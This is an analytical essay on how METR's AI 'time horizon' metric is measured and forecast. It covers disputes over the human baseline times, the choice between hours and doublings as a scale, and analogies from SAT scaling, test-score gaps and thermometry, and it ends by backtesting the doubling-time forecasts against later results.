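Witkin argues in a January 2026 article that the human times are too poor to support any conclusion about the pace of AI progress. METR's publicity describes how long tasks take "humans", but each task has about three successful timings, all from one professional circle. The baseliners had little context for the tasks, some of which fell outside their expertise. They were also paid by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly. Witkin treats the comparison with the maintainers as near-certain evidence that the human times are inflated.

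Many readers replied that if all the times are inflated by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. Witkin disputes that the inflation is uniform, because a specialist can't do a very short task much faster than a baseliner but may do a long one much faster. Specialists' times would then span a narrower range than the baseliners', and AI progress measured in specialists' hours would appear slower.

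The choice of people to time could change the doubling time a lot. Suppose specialists took as long as METR's baseliners on one-hour tasks but only a fifth as long on 27-hour ones. Measured in specialists' time, the rise in the best horizon from one hour to 27 would be a rise from one hour to 5.4. That is 2.4 doublings instead of 4.8, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about seven months.

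The limited evidence on the direction of the error points the other way. In the maintainer experiment, the gap was smallest on the longest of the four issues, although the contractor's fix for that issue was not good enough to accept. Reading instructions also inflates the times for short tasks the most, proportionally. Subtracting five minutes of overhead from both a ten-minute task and a one-hour task makes the longer task 11 times the length of the shorter one, up from six. Such corrections spread out the human times and make AI progress look faster.

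Kwa and colleagues found a larger example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software. Its human times are estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours learning the code. Using those times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for AI systems from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think this may be partly because the estimates were furthest below contractors' times on the easiest issues. The tasks also differ, so the human times may not explain the whole gap. Witkin still seems right that a different reference population could change the doubling time considerably, though it might well make the doubling time shorter.

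The argument that hourly pay encouraged dawdling is weaker. Baseliners were paid the same rate whether they dawdled or started the next task, but the next task also brought a new chance of bonuses. Dawdling would have made sense mainly for someone with no other tasks to do. Kwa and colleagues noticed people giving up too early, as one would expect if other tasks were waiting.

Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and METR's March note confirms this. Witkin expects that proper intervals for the human times would be "enormous". METR's figure for the variation between attempts implies that the geometric mean of three timings should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. This is a large error for one task, but random errors largely cancel over a whole suite. Errors wouldn't cancel if everyone in METR's network were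 unusually fast or slow.

Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, responded to criticisms like these in METR's note on the method's limits, without naming Witkin. Kwa agrees that single horizons are imprecise and that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But Kwa considers the long-run slope, and the date it implies for one-month tasks, more important than the horizon of any particular AI system. Timing people consistently matters most for the slope. Kwa also relies on the range of task lengths, which spans a factor of roughly 10,000 and protects the long-run trend much better than the recent acceleration.

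Witkin does not accept arguments of this kind. Replying to readers on Transformer, which published the article, Witkin maintained that "the proper update is zero", apart from learning that AI is improving at software engineering, which everyone already knew.

### What happens when the human times are uncertain

In a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler, who is outside METR, tested how strongly uncertainty about the human times affects the trend. ErnestScribbler treated each human time as uncertain, allowing for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts and the tasks with only an estimate.

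The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is hard to reconcile with Witkin's view that noise obscures the signal. If the trend depended on a few lucky timings, it should have shifted more when those timings became uncertain.

Counting failed attempts made a bigger difference to the horizons, raising them by 28% to 47%. A failure after six hours suggests the task would have taken that person more than six hours. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.4 hours. If the third person would have finished just after giving up, the geometric mean of all three times is 3.3 hours, which is 35% higher. If that person needed longer, the mean is higher still. At the current pace, raising every horizon by 28% to 47% means that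 horizons reach any given length about 1.3 to 2 months earlier.

A systematic error could be larger. If METR's whole pool differed from the people a reader has in mind by as much as one person usually differs from another, a factor of 2.3, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. More attempts by the same people wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from which people were timed.

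ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks. They might have, either because METR assigned the tasks that way or because less able people avoided the hard ones. Counting only successes would have a similar effect, since the people who finish a very hard task tend to be the best of those who try. In either case, the human times for long tasks would come from faster people than the times for short tasks.

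Suppose ordinary baseliners set the human times for one-hour tasks, while people twice as fast set them for 27-hour tasks. An ordinary baseliner would need 54 hours for the longer tasks, so progress from one hour to 27 would really be progress from one hour to 54, and the doubling time would be 3.0 months instead of 3.6. Checking for this requires knowing who attempted which task, and whether the people on the long tasks were also faster than others on the short ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

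The expert estimates could also introduce a bias that METR's Tom Cunningham warned about. If the experts tended to overestimate the time that long tasks take, progress would seem to speed up as AI systems reached those tasks.

METR's March note gives a reason to expect overestimates. When task lengths are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the human times, seeing how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that removing the noise might lower the horizons of the best AI systems by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% reduction at the top removes about half a doubling. If the measured rise was from one hour to 12, roughly the best horizon when METR wrote the note, losing that half doubling would make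 the doubling time about 17% longer.

The 2025 paper, by contrast, says the human times for the longest tasks are probably too short, because METR discarded failed attempts. Both effects are plausible and they partly offset each other, but nobody knows which is larger. Timing more people on long tasks would help most, but that data is also the most expensive for METR to collect.

### The SAT and the class of 1941

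The SAT, which many American colleges use in admissions, was scaled to an unrepresentative group for half a century. In April 1941 just over 10,000 people took the test, many of them from private schools and applying to selective colleges in the Northeast. The testers set that group's average verbal score at 500 and its standard deviation at 100, and tied the maths scale to the verbal one the following year. They then adjusted each new version for difficulty, so a given score stood for the same performance from year to year.

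By 1990 more than a million students in each graduating class took the SAT, and the averages were about 425 for verbal and 475 for maths. Scores were still comparable over time but had become easy to misread. A student who scored 450 in both subjects seemed equally good at each, but was above average in verbal and below average in maths. Dorans (2002), in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions and Score Interpretations*, argues that a score scale needs maintenance once the average drifts too far from the midpoint.

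In 1995 the College Board, which owns the test, recentred both scales on students from the class of 1990, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 110. The student with two scores of 450 would now get 530 in verbal and 480 in maths for the same answers. The new scores showed more clearly how the student compared with others.

The new scale changed different scores by different amounts. A verbal score of 500 became 580, while 700 became 760. In maths, 500 became 520 and 600 stayed at 600. Verbal scores from 730 upwards all became 800, so the new scale no longer distinguished between some of the strongest students.

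Recentring the SAT had virtually no effect on how well its scores predicted first-year college grades. *Predictions of Freshman Grade-Point Average From the Revised and Recentered SAT I* (Bridgeman, McCamley-Jenkins and Ervin, 2000) compared students who entered 23 colleges in 1994 and 1995. Because the test's content had changed between the two years, the study also put the 1995 students' scores on both the old scale and the new one. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves a correlation unchanged, and the conversion between the two scales was only mildly nonlinear.

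Rules that relied on particular scores had to change. A college that kept a minimum verbal score of 600 would have begun admitting students who would have scored about 525 on the old scale. A forecast of when AI systems will reach 167 hours has the same weakness, because the threshold means something different if the reference population changes.

The SAT result is only partly reassuring about METR's trend, because the two scales depend on their reference populations in different ways. The 1941 group fixed the average and spread of the SAT scale, and a single table could convert every old score to the new scale. METR's baseliners set the length of each task separately, so a new group could change the order of the tasks as well as their lengths.

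METR could find out how much this matters by paying a different group, such as specialists recruited outside its network, to attempt a sample of its short and long tasks. If they were faster by about the same factor at every length, the doubling time would still hold and only the hours would need converting.

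## Choosing the scale on which to draw the line

On Epoch AI's ECI, the scores of the best AI systems rise in a roughly straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024. METR's time horizons, plotted in hours on a linear scale, stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. A reader might expect steady improvement after seeing only the ECI, but explosive growth after seeing only the time horizons.

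Lewis argued in August 2026 that these are the same picture on two scales, and that neither scale measures AI capability in equal steps.

### The same picture twice

Algebra supports the first half of that argument. METR's success curve, with the horizon h written in place of the constant a, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b · (log₂(h) − log₂(t))

This is an item response model in which an AI system's ability is the logarithm of its horizon and a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time. Epoch computes the ECI with a similar formula, using a capability score in place of log₂(h) and a difficulty score for each benchmark in place of log₂(t). If the two abilities move together, an ECI that rises by a fixed amount each year corresponds to a horizon that doubles at fixed intervals. Lewis reports that the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon correlate well.

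Even the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes gives nearly the same line. By Lewis's estimate, every 6 percentage points go with about one doubling of the horizon. The design of the task suite largely explains this figure. The tasks run from about three seconds to 30 hours, which is a factor of 36,000, or roughly 15 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly over those doublings, moving the success curve one doubling to the right would add a fifteenth, or 6.7 points, to the average success rate. (The gain shrinks once a system begins to succeed at the longest tasks, because part of the curve has then moved past the end of the suite.)

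The percentage is still a worse scale than the horizon. If METR added a thousand tasks that take under a minute, every system's percentage would change, and so would the gaps between systems. The horizons would move much less, because they depend mainly on how long a task a system can manage, not on how many tasks of each length there are.

The straightness of the ECI trend also depends on Epoch's assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve, which is the conventional choice. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a one-unit step in capability takes a system from 27% to 50%, another takes it to 73% and another to 88%. These steps count as equal only because of that curve. Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results just as well and would space the systems differently. Changing the curve has little effect on the overall chart, but this is partly because the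 chart contains so little information about spacing. When Lewis replaced every ECI score with its rank, the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the scores, and the chart looked much the same. Rank is a poor measure of progress, since a company could climb 100 places by releasing one large improvement as 100 small ones.

For a forecaster, the apparent conflict between the two charts mostly disappears, because a straight line through the ECI gives nearly the same forecast as a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. The forecast does change if the line is drawn through the horizons in plain hours. If three AI systems released at equal intervals have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, repeating the last increase gives 28 hours for the next system, while repeating the last ratio gives 64.

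### Does human time exaggerate the growth?

Lewis suspects that the exponential growth of the horizons reflects people more than AI systems, because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Lewis could answer a times-table question much faster than a child who hasn't memorised the table, but might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a mathematics PhD qualifying exam, vastly longer than a student on that PhD would take. Psychologists often model the logarithm of completion time as the task's difficulty minus the person's ability, which means that a less able person takes a constant multiple of an abler person's time. METR's maintainers and contractors fit that pattern, with times that differed by a factor of about ten on the same issues.

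Time might behave like this because hard tasks often consist of several easier ones. If every task at one level of difficulty breaks down into three tasks at the level below, a task five levels up takes 243 times as long as one at the bottom. An AI system that gained one level a year would then triple its horizon every year.

In Lewis's example, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and the next version, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same increase is 1.3 doublings, or a gain of about 8 percentage points on METR's tasks.

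Lewis concedes that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that horizons this long have wide confidence intervals, and adds that on 80% horizons the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the problem also appears with other models. In hours, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Multiplying the horizons by a constant, or adding a constant to them, wouldn't change these comparisons.

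Any quantity that grows exponentially has this property, though. When an economy doubles in size, its annual output rises by as much as it did in all its earlier growth, and economists don't conclude that money is the wrong unit for output. The Opus case is good evidence that hours aren't proportional to capability in the everyday sense, but it isn't evidence that the measurements in hours are incorrect.

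Defenders of the time horizon can also reply that the human times do not depend on release dates. Lewis accepts this, and Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, do not challenge the exponential growth either. That growth reflects both how fast AI systems improved on tasks of increasing difficulty and how fast people's times lengthened over the same tasks. Lewis's explanation is compatible with this finding, but it attributes different shares of the growth to the two rates.

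Time also has the practical advantage that employers pay for it. At $100 an hour, the labour in a 293-minute task costs $488 and the labour in a 719-minute task costs $1,198. Someone who wants to know how much paid work is in the largest job an AI system can usually do should therefore use hours rather than their logarithms. But this is not a reason to prefer hours for measuring how much cleverer the system has become.

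Lewis allows that people's intuitions may be wrong, and that capability may really grow exponentially while people perceive its logarithm, as they do with light and sound. The comparison goes back to 1860, when Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, took the smallest difference between two sounds that a listener can notice and assumed that each such difference is an equal increase in sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this assumption yields a law in which sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. The law depends on the assumption, and psychologists and physicists argued for nearly a century about whether sensation could be measured at all.

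### A curve from human time to difficulty

Data can answer the narrower question of whether equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) in METR's success curve with f(log₂(t)), using the same flexible curve f for every AI system. This f is a monotone spline, a curve made of smoothly joined cubic pieces that may flatten out but never falls. If f came out as a straight line, METR's assumption would be right. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system, but these predicted no better than straight lines.

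In a fuller version of the model, Nguyen and Fithian gave each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. They also allowed the results of repeated runs of one system on one task to be correlated. If the runs were independent, METR's model would predict unanimous results, all successes or all failures, for about 60% of the system-task pairs, but 83% were unanimous. Eight runs on the same task therefore provide much less information than eight runs on different tasks.

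To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways, including by average squared error, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both spline models beat the straight line in all 12 combinations, though this is weaker evidence than 12 independent successes because every comparison uses the same runs. The test also held out tasks rather than later AI systems, so it shows that the spline models better predict how known systems do on unfamiliar tasks, but not that they would have better forecast the next system's performance.

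Most of the improvement came from AI systems released around the time of GPT-4. Their horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall in the nearly flat part of the curve, between 2 and 30 minutes. There, a small increase in the chance of success at any task length was enough to raise the horizon from 4 minutes to 15. The straight line and the splines almost coincide for the strongest systems, so a forecaster working from recent horizons would notice little difference.

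In the spline models, an AI system j has ability α, and its horizon is the human time h at which f(log₂(h)) equals α/β, where β is the slope that all the systems share. Computing the horizon therefore requires inverting f. Nguyen and Fithian skipped that step and compared the abilities from their fuller model, rescaled and shifted with just two constants, with the logarithms of METR's published horizons. More surprisingly, these abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than the fuller model's own time horizons did, with a straight line in ability accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms (R² = 0.996).

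This happened because METR's method estimates each horizon from a system's performance on the whole suite. The flat stretch covers only part of the suite, so a straight line gives a good estimate of overall ability even though it fits tasks between 2 and 30 minutes poorly. METR then converts that ability into a human time as if the line were straight throughout.

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that, if the true curve bends, "time horizon" is the wrong name for what METR has estimated, though the estimates remain valuable as estimates of ability. The name is most misleading where the curve is flat, because a slight difference in ability there moves the 50% point a long way along the time axis. METR's figure for a system could therefore be some distance from the human completion time at which the system succeeds half the time.

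The doubling time can be restated as a steady rise in ability, with no mention of hours, and the forecast for the next system's ability stays the same. Equal steps in ability have a definite meaning, because each step adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. Forecasts of when systems will reach a given number of hours are less reliable when that number is beyond the range of the suite. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the curve relating difficulty to human time continues in the same direction after that. The forecast that going from 27 hours to 167 will take 9.5 months assumes that the curve stays straight. If difficulty rose half as steeply with human time over that stretch, it would take 4.7 months, and if it rose twice as steeply, 19.

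Lewis raises an objection that would stand even if every benchmark fitted the simplest item response model perfectly. The scale would then have equal steps in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. But we still wouldn't know how those log-odds relate to being good at mathematics or programming, beyond the fact that more of one usually goes with more of the other.

### How spacing reversed a finding about schools

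Whether unequal steps matter in practice depends on the question, as research on American schools illustrates. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that Black children start kindergarten only modestly behind white children in reading but fall much further behind in the first few years of school. Earlier research had found a large gap before school began. Bond and Lang (2012) asked in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* whether the growth of the gap could come from the spacing of the scores.

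They start with a made-up test of three skills that children learn in order, such as reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading. In the first year, one Black pupil has none of the skills and another has two, while one white pupil has one skill and another has two. Over the next year, every pupil gains one skill. The gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

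| Values given to the four levels | Gap in the first year | Gap in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The second skill adds almost nothing | 1.15 | 0 |
| Only the second skill adds much | 0 | 1.15 |

All three scales keep the levels in the same order, but the gap stays constant on one, shrinks to zero on another and grows from zero on the third.

Bond and Lang then searched for the order-preserving rescalings that would make the gap grow least and most in two large surveys. They also looked for the scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. The table shows how much the reading gap changed from kindergarten to third grade (about age nine), in standard deviations.

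| Scale | Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | Early Childhood Longitudinal Study |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | +0.36 | +0.35 |
| Least growth | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Most growth | +0.58 | +0.64 |
| Best prediction of a later test | −0.05 | +0.26 |

The extreme scales look odd because they have long stretches where extra marks count for almost nothing, followed by sudden jumps. Bond and Lang argue that they are not much stranger than a test with a pass mark. Most readers will probably still find the growth-minimising scale hard to believe, and the bounds are better read as limits than as realistic possibilities.

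The last row is harder to dismiss. In the Youth survey, Bond and Lang chose the scales that gave the highest correlation between a vocabulary test taken before the age of four and a reading test taken in kindergarten. The correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, but a gap that had grown by 0.36 standard deviations on the original scale shrank slightly on the new one. About 18% of third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner, so the top of the new scale is partly guesswork. Two scales can therefore predict almost equally well and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether a gap is growing.

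Item response theory doesn't determine the scale. Bond and Lang explain that if we replace every ability with an increasing function of itself, and adjust the curve relating ability to the probability of a correct answer to match, the model fits the answers exactly as well. Most specialists in educational measurement accept this, though some make an exception for the Rasch model.

The same problem arises when we ask whether one AI developer is pulling away from another. Suppose the leader's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the follower is always 7.2 months behind. When the leader reaches 4 hours, the follower is at 1 hour. Later, the leader is at 64 hours and the follower is at 16. The gap has grown from 3 to 48 in hours, stayed at 2 in doublings, and shrunk from 30 points to about 4 on the scale h/(1 + h), which has a ceiling of 100%. Only the delay of 7.2 months is the same on every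 scale, because it compares the dates on which the two developers reached the same level. Measuring a lead in time therefore avoids the choice of vertical scale.

### Anchoring scores to something outside the test

Researchers who need a meaningful vertical scale can try to tie test marks, which have no natural unit, to an outcome measured in one, such as dollars. Economists call this anchoring. Cunha and Heckman (2008), in *Formulating, Identifying and Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, anchored the scale of children's skills to the effect of those skills on adult outcomes, such as earnings.

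Anchoring test scores to later education gave a different result for the school gap. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) replaced each score with the average years of education that children with that score, in that grade, later completed. If children who scored 11 averaged 10.6 years and those who scored 12 averaged 10.8, the step from 11 to 12 is worth 0.2 years.

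On this scale the reading gap still seemed to widen at first, from 0.20 years of education in kindergarten to 0.60 in third grade. But young children's scores depend a lot on luck, which shrinks gaps on an anchored scale. If a test were pure chance, children with every score would go on to get the same average education, so the gap would be zero however different the two groups were. As tests become more reliable in later grades, there is less shrinkage and the gap appears to grow. Bond and Lang used each child's earlier test results to estimate and correct for this shrinkage. The corrected reading gap was 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade. The maths gap fell from 1.24 years to 0.89, which could be due to chance.

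That is progress, since the gap now has a unit that a parent or a minister can understand, but it still involves choices. Counting years of education treats the last year of school and the last year of a doctorate as equal. When Bond and Lang converted the years into typical earnings, the gap became larger than an ordinary return on those years would suggest, though it still showed no sign of growing. What happens after kindergarten can still matter even if the gap is steady, because low scores at five may predict worse schools at ten, and the anchored score includes the expected effect of those schools.

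An anchor can also come from the test material instead of from later life. In the Lexile system, which American schools use to match children with books, a formula rates each text's difficulty based mainly on the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. A reader's score is the text difficulty at which they should understand about 75% of what they read. Nguyen and Fithian cite this as a forerunner of METR's method, which uses the time humans take on a task instead of the text formula, and 50% instead of 75%. In the general procedure they describe, an analyst first estimates difficulties and abilities from the results alone, then finds the curve that links the difficulties to the anchor, and finally reports each ability as the anchor value that gives a 50% chance of success.

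An anchor of this kind shows what sort of task a score refers to, and the lack of this information is the ECI's main weakness. But an anchor doesn't make the steps equal. Between 2 and 30 minutes, equal steps of human time corresponded to very unequal steps of difficulty, which was only discovered by comparing the anchor with separately estimated difficulties. An anchor may also be wrong for the subject. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that for robots some other property of a task may work better than the time it takes a person, since a person can pick up a cup without thinking.

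### How thermometers came to agree

Scientists once had the same trouble with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in his history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes of the same name follow his account closely. Makers of early thermometers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, then divided the space between into equal parts. Thermometers with different liquids agreed only at those two points.

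| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, one would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, but the only way to learn the true temperature was from a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Anyone who infers AI capability from a time horizon has the same problem if they want to check that the relationship is linear.

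In 1772 the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to test which thermometer fluid expands evenly with temperature. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and the temperatures of other mixtures can be calculated the same way. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer showed 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc chose mercury because it came closest. But his calculation assumes that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, and leading theorists of heat disagreed about that. John Dalton thought De Luc's mixtures were really hotter than calculated, while René-Just Haüy thought they were colder.

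Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by assuming only that two thermometers of the same type should give the same reading at the same temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because the glass expands too. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 354, and one made with another kind read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that this proved only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct.

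METR has in effect run Regnault's test by measuring the trend with two suites of tasks. The suites gave similar doubling times over the long run but different ones for the period since 2023. Like mercury thermometers, the method was consistent over the range where it had the most data and less consistent towards the top.

In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He based it on an ideal heat engine, which turns heat into work as it passes from hot to cold. On this scale a unit of heat does the same amount of work for every degree it falls. In 1854 Thomson and James Joule proposed another such scale, on which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Today's Kelvin scale developed from the 1854 scale.

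In modern terms, the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the 1854 one. Every doubling of the Kelvin temperature adds about 222 degrees on the 1848 scale, and absolute zero lies infinitely far down, as does a horizon of zero minutes on METR's logarithmic axis. Neither scale depends on mercury, alcohol or air, and each makes a law of heat simple. So even with a successful theory, scientists still had to choose between a scale and its logarithm, which is the same as the choice between hours and doublings. Thomson called the 1854 definition "more convenient". It stayed close to existing thermometers. Between 0 and 300 degrees, it differed from an air thermometer by at most about 0.4 degrees, according to NYU's notes, whereas the 1848 scale read 180 when the air thermometer read 200.

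Nobody could build an ideal engine, so scientists had to approach the new scale using their existing instruments. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled, which an ideal gas would not do. They used the cooling to calculate how far an air thermometer was from the absolute scale. The calculation used ordinary air-thermometer readings in place of absolute temperatures, but the two were close enough for the correction to be an improvement despite the apparent circularity. Later physicists proposed repeating the calculation with the corrected temperatures.

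Some philosophers concluded that the choice of scale is a convention. Ernst Mach held that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people picked a standard, and Henri Poincaré argued that scientists choose standards of equal time that make the laws of physics simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists reply that this view makes it hard to explain why different methods of measurement so often converge, or what scientists are improving when they make an instrument more accurate.

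On either view, simplicity was strong evidence in the case of temperature because the same scale made more than one law simple. On the Kelvin scale, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is very nearly proportional to temperature, and the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine is the difference between its two temperatures divided by the hotter one. Nobody had adjusted the scale to make both laws simple. One straight line is much weaker evidence, because rescaling can straighten any series that keeps rising.

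The logarithm of human time does better than that. METR's baseliners supplied the times without reference to AI systems' release dates, and AI progress is roughly linear on the resulting scale. The log-odds of success also fall roughly linearly as tasks get longer, except between 2 and 30 minutes. These two regularities are a good reason to forecast in doublings rather than hours, but a weaker reason to believe that every doubling is an equal advance in capability, because both come from the same few hundred tasks. A third regularity, on tasks that METR didn't choose, would strengthen the case considerably.

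## Testing the forecast against later results

A forecaster who has settled on doublings still doesn't know whether a line through them forecasts anything. New results will show that in time. A backtest gives an earlier answer by applying a forecasting rule to past data only and scoring it on what came next. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a past date and use only the data that existed then.
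2. Write down the rule, the exact quantity it forecasts and the probability of each range of outcomes.
3. Make the same forecasts with a rival rule, such as "no change" or an older growth rate.
4. Score both rules against the outcome with a proper scoring rule.
5. Repeat from other starting dates and over other distances.

The rival rule is there because some forecasts are too easy. "Higher than last year" comes true on any rising series.

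A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose someone thinks an AI system has a 70% chance of passing a test. If the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the penalty is just the size of the error, those averages become 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster can get a lower penalty by exaggerating. Nguyen and Fithian used proper rules to compare their spline models with METR's straight line.

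Scores for numerical forecasts can also depend on the scale. Suppose one person forecasts a horizon of 6 hours, another forecasts 50, and the outcome is 27. The forecast of 6 is closer in hours, with an error of 21 against 23, but the forecast of 50 is much closer in doublings, with an error of 0.9 against 2.2. The logarithmic score, which is proper, avoids this problem. It is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to a narrow band around the outcome. Rescaling changes the labels at the edges of the band but not the probability inside it, so the same forecaster wins on every scale.

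### The costs of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran a backtest of this kind on the costs of technologies as varied as transistors, polyester and Japanese beer. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling.

Their rule is a random walk with drift. Write y(t) for the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Then

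y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. In an ordinary regression, a bad year leaves the trend line where it was. In a random walk, it moves the starting point for every later year. The forecast for τ years ahead is therefore the latest value, not the latest point on a fitted line, plus τ times the average change over the previous m years.

Farmer and Lafond set m at five, which takes six years of data, and forecast from every possible starting year. Up to a limit of 20 years ahead, this gave them 6,391 forecasts. If the random walk is right, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

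τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. When m is five, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty, so the typical error, measured in logarithms, is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

The errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks come in runs, with one bad year tending to follow another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra number, the same for all 53 technologies and chosen to match the errors. The predicted spread of the errors then matched the actual spread. There was some sign that progress more than 11 years ahead was slower than forecast, but few of the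 series were long enough to test that.

A forecaster can use the distribution of past errors to estimate how wrong a new forecast might be. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. If that trend continued, the price would be about $0.15 in 2030. The error formula gives a 95% range of about $0.02 to $1.20, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

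The obvious alternative to a trend over time is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. If production grows exponentially, the two rules are nearly equivalent. A good forecasting record for either is therefore poor evidence about whether time or production drives costs down.

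The test uses some information that forecasters would not have had at the time. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies by looking at each whole series, so they could exclude a technology whose cost stopped falling. They left out nuclear power because its cost rose. Someone forecasting in the 1960s could not have known to do that, and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades.

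The units in this data were far from ideal. A television from the end of the series is much better than one from the beginning, so "the cost of a television" isn't the cost of a fixed product. Farmer and Lafond expect that better units would improve the forecasts, but the forecasts were useful without them.

### The time horizon since early 2025

METR's first chart ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025. At the time, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 50 minutes. Without using any later data, extrapolating from that estimate with a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 6 hours after 20 months.

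A four-month doubling time gives about 27 hours. METR's original report noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, so this alternative isn't purely a product of hindsight. However, only six data points supported the faster rate, according to the early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons*.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The four-month rule's exact match with this figure is partly luck, because the system with the 27-hour horizon could have come out at any time up to 20 November, 21 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four-month rule gives 19 hours at 18 months and 32 hours at 21 months. The seven-month rule gives between 5 and 7 hours over the same period, so it is less accurate whatever the release date.

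METR scored all the systems released in between on one suite, TH1.1, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes on that suite, and both rules start from that value.

| AI system | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven-month rule | Four-month rule | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
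| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |

Both rules were too slow each time, and the four-month rule was always closer. An early hint of this came from Kwa and colleagues, who reported that o3, released in April 2025, was already above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

The seven-month rule missed badly when judged by the paper's interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days. Those limits give 5 to 11 hours after 20 months, and the actual figure was 27 hours. But the interval covers only uncertainty about the past slope, mostly from the choice of tasks. It isn't a forecast interval, because it leaves out the possibility that the slope will change.

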